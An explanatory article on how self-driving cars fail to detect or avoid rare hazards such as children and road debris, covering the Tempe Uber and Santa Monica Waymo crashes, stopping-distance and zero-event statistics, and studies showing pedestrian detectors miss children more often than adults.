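# Finding rare hazards in autonomous driving: undetected children, debris and test-track replicas

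## How a self-driving car can fail to avoid a child

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, which is a set of sensors and computers that can do all of the driving within set limits, with nobody watching the road. Several companies run such cars as taxis. Waymo had an estimated 3,067 cars with its fifth-generation system in January 2026, according to *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

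Rare hazards are dangerous situations that self-driving cars seldom or never encounter on the road, such as a toddler in the lane or a ladder that has fallen off a truck. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Based on federal records, this was only the second contact between a Waymo car and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

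Two contacts are too few to learn much from, so engineers look for such hazards deliberately. They stage them on closed tracks with dummies, search recorded driving for unnoticed errors, study moments when a human took over, and run simulations. All of these methods find failures, but a failure is hard to interpret or fix until engineers know which part of the driving task the car got wrong.

### Who is driving

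People often confuse tests of driver assistance with tests of automated driving systems. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and remains responsible, whereas an automated driving system does all of the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association, defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance that can both steer and brake is Level 2, and automated driving systems are Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes, uses the same levels. At Level 3, a human must still take back control when prompted. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its operating limits. A Level 5 system would have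 no such limits.

A car's automation level depends on the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one street and Level 0 on the next. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. A test in which a car knocks down a dummy with only emergency braking active, or with a Level 2 feature on and no human touching the pedal, is therefore weak evidence about robotaxis. It may still be a serious finding about that car, but the safety of driver assistance also depends on a human who is supposed to brake.

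NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its makers intend the finished version to be one, whether or not a safety operator is in the driver's seat.

Every system below Level 5 is designed for particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, which together are called its operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) argues that any measurement of safety has to refer to this domain. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, drove themselves only on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. A toddler on one of these routes at dusk in dry weather would therefore be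 inside the domain, while a toddler in a snowstorm would be outside it.

The toddler is also a vulnerable road user, someone not protected by a vehicle. The legal definition NHTSA uses covers everyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a toddler steps out from between two parked cars while a robotaxi comes down the street at 25 mph. The first step is sensing. Cameras record light, while radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure distance by timing the echo. The second step is detection, which picks out separate objects from this data. Classification then labels each object as, for example, a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or unknown. Tracking links the latest detection of an object to earlier ones, and the software uses this history to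 calculate the object's speed and heading.

The prediction system then estimates where the toddler will be over the next few seconds. In *Taming the Long Tail of Autonomous Driving Challenges*, a lecture from about 2019, Anguelov, who then led research at Waymo, said predictions could cover anywhere from one second to ten or more, and mentioned clues such as whether a person is looking at the car. The planner chooses a path and speed based on the prediction, and the brakes then have to carry out the plan.

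Machine learning makes these steps harder to separate. Anguelov described an intermediate design, a neural network that received the output of Waymo's perception software as a top-down picture of the map, the traffic lights and the other road users. It learned from recorded driving to produce the car's next positions directly. It handled most simple situations but overran a turn that lay beyond the edge of its picture. A system trained end to end learns to turn raw sensor data into a path or into steering and braking. It may contain no separate "child" label for an engineer to check, in which case the engineer has to work out what failed by changing the scene and watching how the car responds.

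### How much road a stop takes

All of these steps use up time, and time uses up road. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the child's appearance and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. At 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², the car covers 5.6 m before it begins to slow and another 7.8 m while slowing. It needs about 13.4 m in all.

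Another half second of delay adds 5.6 m to the stopping distance, for a total of 19.0 m. If the toddler is standing 13.4 m away, the faster system stops the car just short of her. The slower system has only 2.2 m left to brake in, and the car hits her at about 21 mph, most of its original speed.

A braking rate of 8 m/s² is reasonable for a dry road. Police in Tempe determined that Uber's car could average 0.92 g there, or about 9 m/s², though Uber's software capped its own braking at 7 m/s², as NTSB reported. The formula also somewhat underestimates the braking distance, since it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Uber had limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s² per second, so the car took 1.4 s to reach the 7 m/s² cap. At 25 mph, that limit increases the braking distance from 9 m to about 16 m. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would reduce the distance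 to about 11 m.

### Five failures and their repairs

In the simplest failure, the system never detects the child. Too few laser pulses may hit such a small body, or the software may discard the ones that do. The fix is to improve the sensors or train the detector on more examples of small people.

A system can also *detect the child too late* for the car to stop before reaching them. Faster processing will fix this if slow processing caused the delay, but it will help little if parked cars hid the child until the last moment. In that situation, the car has to approach more slowly or keep further away from the parked cars.

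Sometimes the software *detects the child and then loses her*. A car's bonnet hides her or the detector misses her, and the software deletes her from its list of tracked objects or treats her as a new one. The tracker needs better memory so that it keeps an object, along with its speed and heading, through a short gap.

A system may track a child but *not recognise her as a child*. It may classify her as a bag, a post or a vehicle, and predict that she will behave like one. Engineers can train the classifier on children in more postures and types of clothing. They can also make the car's response depend less on the label, so that the car slows for anything moving into its path.

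Finally, the system can *recognise the child and respond wrongly*. It may predict that she will wait at the kerb, plan a swerve when there is no room, or brake too gently. A car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, detected a child-sized dummy on a test track but still hit it. Training on more pictures of children would not fix this kind of failure, because the car already recognises the child.

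The first of these five failures is the only one in which the car did not see the child. The sensors were working in the other four, so an engineer who blames those failures on the sensors will improve the wrong part of the system.

The death in Tempe is the best-documented case of such a failure, although the victim was an adult. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system classified her as the car approached at about 45 mph.

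| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
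| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. It was roughly 110 m away at the time, 5.6 s before impact. With a half-second delay and Uber's braking cap of 7 m/s², the formula gives a stopping distance of about 38 m. Because braking builds up slowly, the actual distance would be about 51 m, which is still less than half the distance available.

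The system then failed in several ways. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her tracking history, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that had not yet moved. It gave objects labelled "other" no expected destination and treated them as stationary. The road was within the operational design domain, and the test route ran along city streets where people cross away from crosswalks, but according to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for such crossings.

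The system recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact, but it was designed to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The car travelled nearly 19 m in that second. By then full braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the design allowed only a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

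The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The Volvo that Uber had converted had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system drove, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands.

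Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, correctly reported that the system had detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, but it wrongly listed "pedestrian" among the labels that the software had tried. An engineer relying on that account would think the car had recognised her as a pedestrian at least some of the time, and would look for a different fault.

Uber fixed the faults separately. It changed prediction so that an object keeps its past positions when its label changes, removed the one-second pause, and let the car brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. It also moved its own radars to another frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber told the NTSB that when it replayed the crash data through the new software, the system correctly labelled the woman at 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is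 encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new software included other changes, the result cannot show how much each repair contributed.

The Santa Monica crash of January 2026 much more closely resembles the case of the toddler between parked cars. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a girl got out of the last of five vehicles queued at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, through the gap behind a large SUV. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its right headlight, and she had minor injuries. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings on 3 March 2026.

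Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the car and the human brake equally hard, the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later would account for the whole difference in speed. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the reaction time the model assumes for the human driver.

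If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the child too late only because other vehicles had hidden her, and its detector needs no repair. The remaining possible fault is the car's approach speed. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, and said it would look at how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones.

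By the stopping formula, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping completely from just under 16 mph, so a car approaching at 15 mph with the same reaction time and braking would have stopped before it reached the child. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

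## Why a dangerous situation may never appear in fleet data

Fleet data consists of the sensor recordings, driving logs and event reports that a robotaxi company's cars collect on public roads. It is the company's main record of how its cars behave, but it only covers situations they have encountered, so some dangerous situations will probably be missing from it.

Some hazards are so rare that a fleet is unlikely to encounter them in all the miles it drives. A fleet with a clean record may therefore still consist of cars that would run over a toddler lying in the lane. Engineers can't ignore these hazards just because each is rare, since some can kill and there are so many kinds that cars keep encountering one or another of them.

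### What an empty record rules out

Suppose the cars in a fleet meet a certain hazard λ times per mile on average, and that one encounter makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the fleet drives m miles without meeting the hazard is then

P(no encounters) = exp(−λm)

If a car comes across a toddler lying in the lane once per billion miles, the expected number of encounters, λm, is 0.1 after 100 million miles, so there is a 90% chance that the fleet has never encountered one. After a billion miles, the chance is still 37%.

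In practice nobody knows λ, so engineers use the empty record to calculate an upper bound on it. They set exp(−λm) equal to 0.05 to find the rate at which a record this empty would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This gives a 95% upper bound of λ = 2.996/m, or roughly 3/m. If a fleet has never met a hazard in 300 million miles, it could therefore still meet that hazard as often as once every 100 million miles. The bound covers only how often the hazard occurs, and an empty record contains no evidence about how the cars would respond to it.

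Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a fatal failure, then n miles with no such failure give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. Rearranged, this becomes

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers would have R = 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, which matches the 3/m rule. A hundred test cars would have to drive day and night at 25 mph for about 12.5 years, without a death, to reach that confidence.

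Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies put them on sale.

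Fleets have grown since 2016, when Google's had 55 cars. Waymo, which began as Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page. Three months earlier, Waymo had put the total at 220.6 million. At that pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion.

### How many kinds of hazard there are

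The toddler is only one of many hazards, and most of the difficulty comes from their number. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. One of Koopman's examples is a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign up, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination.

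A fleet can meet hazards regularly and still miss most kinds of them, because objects and conditions combine in so many ways. Ten kinds of object in ten positions on the road, under ten kinds of lighting and in ten kinds of weather, make 10,000 situations. Suppose each is a hazard that a fleet meets on average once per billion miles. In 100 million miles, the fleet will have about 1,000 encounters with these hazards, or one every 100,000 miles. The chance that it never meets a given hazard is exp(−0.1), so about 9,050 of the 10,000 kinds will be missing from the data. The fleet will have met about 900 kinds exactly once and only about 50 more than once.

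In this example, a big enough fleet would eventually catch up, since only 5% of the kinds would remain unmet after 3 billion miles. That is unlikely to happen with real hazards, because there are probably even rarer kinds. Suppose there are another 100,000 kinds, each of which a fleet meets once per 10 billion miles. Together, they would occur as often as the first 10,000 kinds combined.

| Miles driven | Kinds unmet, of the first 10,000 | Kinds unmet, of the rarer 100,000 | Average miles between encounters with a new kind |
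|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 90% | 99% | 53,000 |
| 300 million | 74% | 97% | 58,000 |
| 1 billion | 37% | 90% | 79,000 |
| 3 billion | 5% | 74% | 126,000 |
| 10 billion | Almost none | 37% | 272,000 |

Increasing the driving tenfold, from 300 million miles to 3 billion, only about doubles the distance driven between one new kind of hazard and the next. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of encounters comes from kinds that are individually very rare. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows how many kinds of hazard there are or how their rates are spread. Koopman expects the real distribution to be heavy-tailed, and he doubts that companies will solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future.

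Rare hazards matter because they can cause serious harm. Koopman compares them to the top prize in a lottery. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets almost certainly leaves out the result that matters most. For a fleet, the equivalent is a fatal crash. At the US rate, a death is about three times as likely per mile as the grand prize is per ticket, but a million miles of driving would still almost certainly not include one.

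Suppose the cars perfectly handle all but 11 of the first 10,000 kinds in the example, but kill someone whenever they meet one of those 11. Those 11 kinds alone would cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate in 2013. The fleet would still have a one in three chance of meeting none of them in 100 million miles. The chance would fall to about 5% after 275 million miles, which matches Kalra and Paddock's result.

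A long record without deaths puts a limit on the combined danger of everything the cars handle badly, but it's much weaker evidence about any single hazard. If the toddler is the only one of the 10,000 hazards that the cars get wrong, that failure adds 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive billions of miles before the effect was noticeable in the overall death rate.

### Rare, unusual and under-represented

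Engineers and journalists often call all of these situations "edge cases", a term that doesn't separate the rare from the unusual. A situation is rare if cars seldom encounter it, and unusual if it looks unlike what they have encountered before. A toddler in the lane is rare, but toddlers and lanes are both ordinary sights. A better example of an unusual situation is someone walking down the street with a disco ball, which the head of the self-driving company May Mobility mentioned to the technology news site Tech Brew.

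Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents or leaves out, whether or not people find it strange. His example is a system that has learned from dry roads and wet roads. A damp road lies between the two sets of examples, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both sets, so the system has no similar examples to learn from. An oil spill on dry tarmac can occur in ordinary dry-weather driving, but it happens so seldom that the examples don't include it.

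A rare hazard and an edge case are different things. If a company stages a toddler in the lane hundreds of times and trains its system on the recordings, the toddler is no longer an edge case for that system, though the situation remains just as rare on the road. A disco ball may be an edge case without being much of a hazard. Common things can be edge cases too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

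This definition has a practical advantage over the everyday one. Tech Brew reports that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, don't count as edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman would say that a car that mishandles a school bus has met an edge case, however common school buses are, and that the company needs to respond to it as it would to a rare one.

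He goes too far, though, in claiming that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment defect must come from something it was under-trained on. Uber's car in Tempe delayed braking for one second because its engineers had programmed it to, so more training data would not have removed the delay.

### Hazards that leave no entry in the log

A car can meet a hazard without the company finding out. Suppose a robotaxi passes a toddler sitting at the edge of the road and its detector misses her. She stays where she is. The car doesn't brake, nobody takes over and there is no contact to report. The log lists the objects the software detected, and she isn't among them. An engineer who later searches the log for toddlers near the lane won't find her, and may conclude that the car has never been near one.

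When a detector misses a hazard, it also removes the evidence that the car met it, so the gap in the data is hard to notice. For example, if a detector misses people in yellow raincoats, a count of pedestrians by clothing colour will include few yellow raincoats, just as it would in a city where few people wear them.

The effect on the statistics is simple to work out. If the software detects the hazard in a fraction p of encounters, entries appear in the log at a rate of pλ rather than λ. An empty log then gives

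λ ≤ 3/(pm)

If a fleet logs no toddlers in 300 million miles and its detector never misses one, the upper bound on the encounter rate is one per 100 million miles. If the detector finds only one toddler in ten, the bound weakens to one per 10 million. If it finds none, the empty log puts no limit on the rate. An engineer would need to know p, the probability that the detector finds a toddler, to tell which case applies, but the fleet data was supposed to reveal p.

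After the Tempe crash, investigators could work out what had gone wrong because Uber's software had recorded every label it gave the woman. If the detector had missed her altogether, there would have been no labels to study.

A collision usually leaves other traces, such as a jolt, damage or a police report, so the gap is much more likely to hide a near miss than a crash. Engineers most want to find near misses because they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The toddler may still be visible in the raw camera and lidar recordings if the company kept them, and engineers can search these with better software than the car had at the time.

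A car's requests for help are also an incomplete record of the hazards it handles poorly. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to advise a car when its software is uncertain what to do. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, so a car may not request help in the situations where it needs it.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard, gives engineers a way to organise this problem. It covers what the industry calls the safety of the intended functionality. This means hazards that arise when no part has broken but the design itself falls short, as when a working detector misses small people. The standard sorts situations by whether the engineers know about them and by whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. For a robotaxi, the four groups might look like this:

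| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult uses a crosswalk in daylight. Engineers have tested this many times, and the car stops. | A child-sized dummy moves out from behind a parked van. Engineers have tested this, and the car hits it. |
| **Unknown** | A man carries a disco ball across the street. Nobody has tested this, but the car would stop. | A toddler lies in the lane. Nobody has tested this, and the car would hit her. |

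Engineers deal with known unsafe situations by changing the design or keeping the car away from them, for instance by narrowing its operational design domain. They have to search for the unknown unsafe ones. Each situation they find becomes known, and a successful repair makes it safe. Because the search will never be complete, the standard requires a company to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

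"Known" here means known to the engineers, so a situation can happen on the road many times and stay unknown, as with the toddler whom the detector missed at the roadside. A fleet can drive for years without an incident in either of the unknown groups, so nobody could use its crash record alone to distinguish a case like the disco ball from one like the toddler.

### Whether today's fleets are large enough

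All this was arguably truer in 2016 than it is now. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a fleet would meet an event that happens once every million miles about four times a week, and engineers would soon have plenty of recordings of anything that common.

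Waymo's crash record is also very good. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the list of crashes so others can check it. Even if the human estimate were twice the true figure, a large difference would remain.

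This is strong evidence that the cars handle ordinary pedestrians well. But the count combines pedestrians of all ages, and dividing it by age quickly leaves small numbers. Suppose 1% of the 93 expected crashes would have involved toddlers. Even if Waymo's cars were no better with toddlers than human drivers, there would be about a 40% chance of no such crash so far. Cruise acknowledged that its cars had little exposure to children.

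A fleet's total mileage also overstates what it has sampled, because hazards differ from place to place. Waymo's 271.3 million miles break down as follows, with the 3/m rule applied to each area separately:

| Area | Miles through June 2026 | A local hazard the fleet has never met could still occur once every |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 31 million miles |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 27 million miles |
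| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 22 million miles |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 7 million miles |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 2.9 million miles |

None of these areas has long snowy winters, so another 100 million miles of driving in them would add little data on sledges sliding into the road or children in snowsuits.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but many hazards also cluster in time. Koopman's examples include Halloween, the first day of school and students who dash across a busy road from the bus a few minutes before class. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week still encounters Halloween only once a year. He also mentions power cuts, which can confuse many robotaxis at once.

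Tesla's robotaxi fleet is much smaller. The company announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December 2026. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it didn't make clear whether this included miles with a human supervisor on board. Even taking the figure at face value, a hazard's absence from those miles would rule out only that robotaxis meet it more than about once every 3.3 million miles. Tesla's customers drive far greater distances with its driver assistance, and their cars may well record hazards that no robotaxi has met. But a human supervises those drives, so the recordings often show how the driver responded to the hazard rather than what the car would have done alone.

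Most of what any fleet records is also routine. Tech Brew reported that Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data her fleet collects is helpful. The low share prompted Motional to create Omnitag, a system that searches the data for the useful part. "Helpful" has no precise definition here, so multiplying Waymo's mileage by 1% would not give its real experience. Still, her remark fits the arithmetic above, in which more driving mostly repeats situations the cars have already encountered.

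Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and gives this as a reason for using simulation to look for the rarest events. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would meet a once-in-a-billion-miles hazard about every five years on average. Fleets now drive enough miles for researchers to measure how often the cars injure people, and may soon drive enough to compare death rates with some confidence, but they are still far too small to have met every kind of hazard that can kill someone.

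### Whether a car can handle what it has never met

A better reply to the argument is that a car doesn't need to have encountered a hazard before to handle it, and human drivers seldom have. Edwin Olson, May Mobility's chief executive, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case fails because new situations keep appearing. A 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has little experience, he argues, but can reason about a situation she has never seen. A system with some understanding of how people and objects behave would need much less data than one that memorises cases.

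If he is right, the example should count only hazards that the system would treat differently from one another, rather than all 10,000 kinds. A car that brakes for anything solid in its path may respond the same way to a toddler, a dog or a mattress, in good light or bad. Thousands of kinds of hazard would then reduce to a handful, and a fleet could encounter all of those in a few weeks.

While driving, Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog down the road. He didn't need to recognise the hazard to avoid it, only to notice that something was wrong. He doubts that current autonomous systems do this reliably, for the same reason that they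 don't reliably ask for help.

Remote assistance can't make up for gaps in fleet data when a hazard appears suddenly. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 110 m in ten seconds.

Waymo's crash record somewhat supports Olson's view. Over 271 million miles, its cars must have met many situations for the first time, and the injury figures would be much worse if they had failed at most of them. But the cars have mostly met the more common situations, and many mistakes do no harm, for example when a child the car failed to detect happens to stay on the kerb.

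To test directly whether the system generalises to new hazards, the company would set aside certain kinds before training, such as people lying down, and remove every example of them from the training data. It would then stage those hazards many times and compare the failure rate with that for hazards the system had trained on. If the two rates were close, the system would be generalising. People outside the training team should choose the hazards, because engineers tend to think of the same situations when they test a system as when they train it. The car would also need enough road to stop in, since a toddler who appears 5 m ahead of a car doing 25 mph would test only the brakes.

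By the zero-event bound, if testers picked n kinds of hazard at random and the car handled all of them, they could be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 3/n of all kinds. Testing 300 kinds would bring the bound down to 1%. But in the example with 10,000 kinds, failing on 11 was enough to match the human death rate, and to rule that out the car would have to handle about 2,700 kinds without a failure. The testers could also pick only from hazards that somebody had thought of.

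Some evidence suggests that staging one version of each hazard would not be enough. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked whether eight openly available driving systems that passed a hard test would also pass easier versions of it, as most test methods assume. Most of the systems did not do so consistently. Commercial robotaxis may do better, but with a system like those eight, testers can't assume that a car that stops for a toddler who steps out 15 m ahead will also stop for one who steps out 25 m ahead.

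## Why small children and objects on the ground are hard to detect

Sensors collect less data on an object the farther away it is. A car at 55 mph needs about 50 m to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², so it has to detect an obstacle from at least that far away. At that distance, a small child or a box takes up very little of the sensor data, and the software that interprets the data was trained mostly on examples of upright adults.

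### What the sensors receive from 50 m away

An object of height h at distance d fills a vertical angle of

θ = arctan(h/d)

Lidar scans the scene in horizontal lines, each at a slightly different angle. Suppose the lines are 0.1° apart and the car also has a camera with 30 pixels per degree, which is roughly 1,920 pixels across a 64° view. At 50 m they would receive the following:

| Object | Height | Angle | Lidar lines | Camera pixels, top to bottom |
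|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.25 m | 0.29° | 3 | 9 |
| Child of about six | 1.15 m | 1.3° | 13 | 40 |
| Adult | 1.75 m | 2.0° | 20 | 60 |

A toddler lying flat is no taller than the box. If the laser pulses are also 0.1° apart horizontally, a box 0.25 m wide reflects at most nine of them, and only four if they are poorly aligned with it. That may be enough to detect an object, but not to tell whether it is cardboard or a child.

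Resolution matters much less in slow traffic. A car at 25 mph can stop in 13.4 m, and at that distance the box spans 11 lidar lines and 32 pixels. Limited resolution therefore explains missed debris on a fast road much better than it explains a missed toddler on a residential street.

Holes are harder to see than boxes because they don't stick up into the sensors' view. Neighbouring scan lines from a lidar 2 m above the ground hit a flat road about 2.3 m apart at a distance of 50 m, so a hole half a metre long will usually fall between them. In the image from a camera at the same height and distance, the hole is less than one pixel tall because the viewing angle is so shallow. At 20 m the lines are 0.35 m apart and the hole is about four pixels tall, but a car doing 45 mph can't stop in that distance. Cruise's cars had trouble with holes too.

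Radar works in darkness and fog and directly measures how fast an object is approaching, but its resolution is coarse. A radar that separates directions 1° apart can't distinguish two objects less than about 0.9 m apart at 50 m, so the much stronger echo from a parked car's metal may hide a child standing beside it. The radar could distinguish the child by her speed if she were running towards it, but a child running straight across the road hardly changes her distance from the radar. Stationary debris approaches the car at the same speed as the road surface, manhole covers and signs, so software that filters out their echoes to prevent false alarms will also filter out the debris.

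*DeepFusion* (2022) tested combinations of sensors on *nuScenes* (2019), a public collection of driving recordings, and found that radar added little for pedestrians. It scored detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. A lidar detector scored 77.1 out of 100 on pedestrians. Adding a camera raised the score by 6.6 points, and adding radar as well raised it by another 0.9. Radar may well help more in fog, which an average over ordinary driving would hardly reflect.

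Better sensors can't help when something blocks the view. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that even a small hidden area beside a parked vehicle can conceal a child completely. They add that young children can run at 10 km/h, twice the speed of the child dummy in standard tests. A child who emerges 1 m from a car's path reaches that path in 0.72 s at the test speed and 0.36 s at a run. In those times, a car at 25 mph covers 8 m and 4 m, but it needs 13.4 m to stop. In the paper's simulation, a car following a rule that would let it stop for a hidden child had to drive far slower past parked vehicles, even without worst-case assumptions.

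### Detectors that miss children more often than adults

A detector learns what people look like from labelled images, and developers test it on similar images. Many of the labels don't distinguish children from adults. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) notes that two widely used sets of pedestrian videos, PIE and JAAD, have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users. The nuScenes recordings have a label for children, but the standard test puts children in a "pedestrian" class that consists mostly of adults, so a detector could miss most of the children and still get a good score.

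For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues added the missing labels by hand to 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled disagreements. They included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children. They ran eight well-known detectors on the images, four designed for many kinds of object and four for pedestrians. They counted a pedestrian as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

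In the latest version of the study, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of the children on average and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. All eight were significantly worse at detecting children, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The better detectors did not have smaller gaps. PRNet missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, while Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, so a child was five times as likely as an adult to go undetected by Faster R-CNN. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63%, but that figure comes from only about 70 children and could easily be off by 10 points.

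Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors were clearly worse at detecting children. Most of the methods in that audit used hand-designed features, so the problem existed before the move to deep learning and continued after it.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because children take up less of the image. If size were the whole explanation, detectors should find a 1.15 m child at 33 m as often as a 1.75 m adult at 50 m, since both are equally tall in the image. The researchers didn't compare children and adults of equal image height, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of scarce training examples. The gap remained when they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test. This rules out the larger number of adults in the test as the cause, but not the mix of ages in the detectors' training data.

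The main objection to applying Li and colleagues' numbers to robotaxis is that they tested research detectors, not deployed cars. Each detector processed one camera image at a time, whereas a robotaxi combines several sensors and many images per second. Misses aren't independent from one image to the next, because whatever hides a child in one image, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, probably hides her in the next. If they were independent, a detector that misses 44% of children would miss a given child in five consecutive images only 1.6% of the time. The study is good evidence that publicly available detectors are worse at detecting children than adults, but very weak evidence about how often a Waymo car would miss a child.

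### Why adding lidar doesn't close the gap

In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) tested detectors that use lidar as well as cameras, and have since added models from 2026. They retrained the detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes rather than the usual 10. One of the 2026 models, CCF, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the common classes but only 9.2 on those with fewer than 5,000 examples. CenterPoint, an established lidar-only detector, scored 0.1 on children and 0.1 on strollers.

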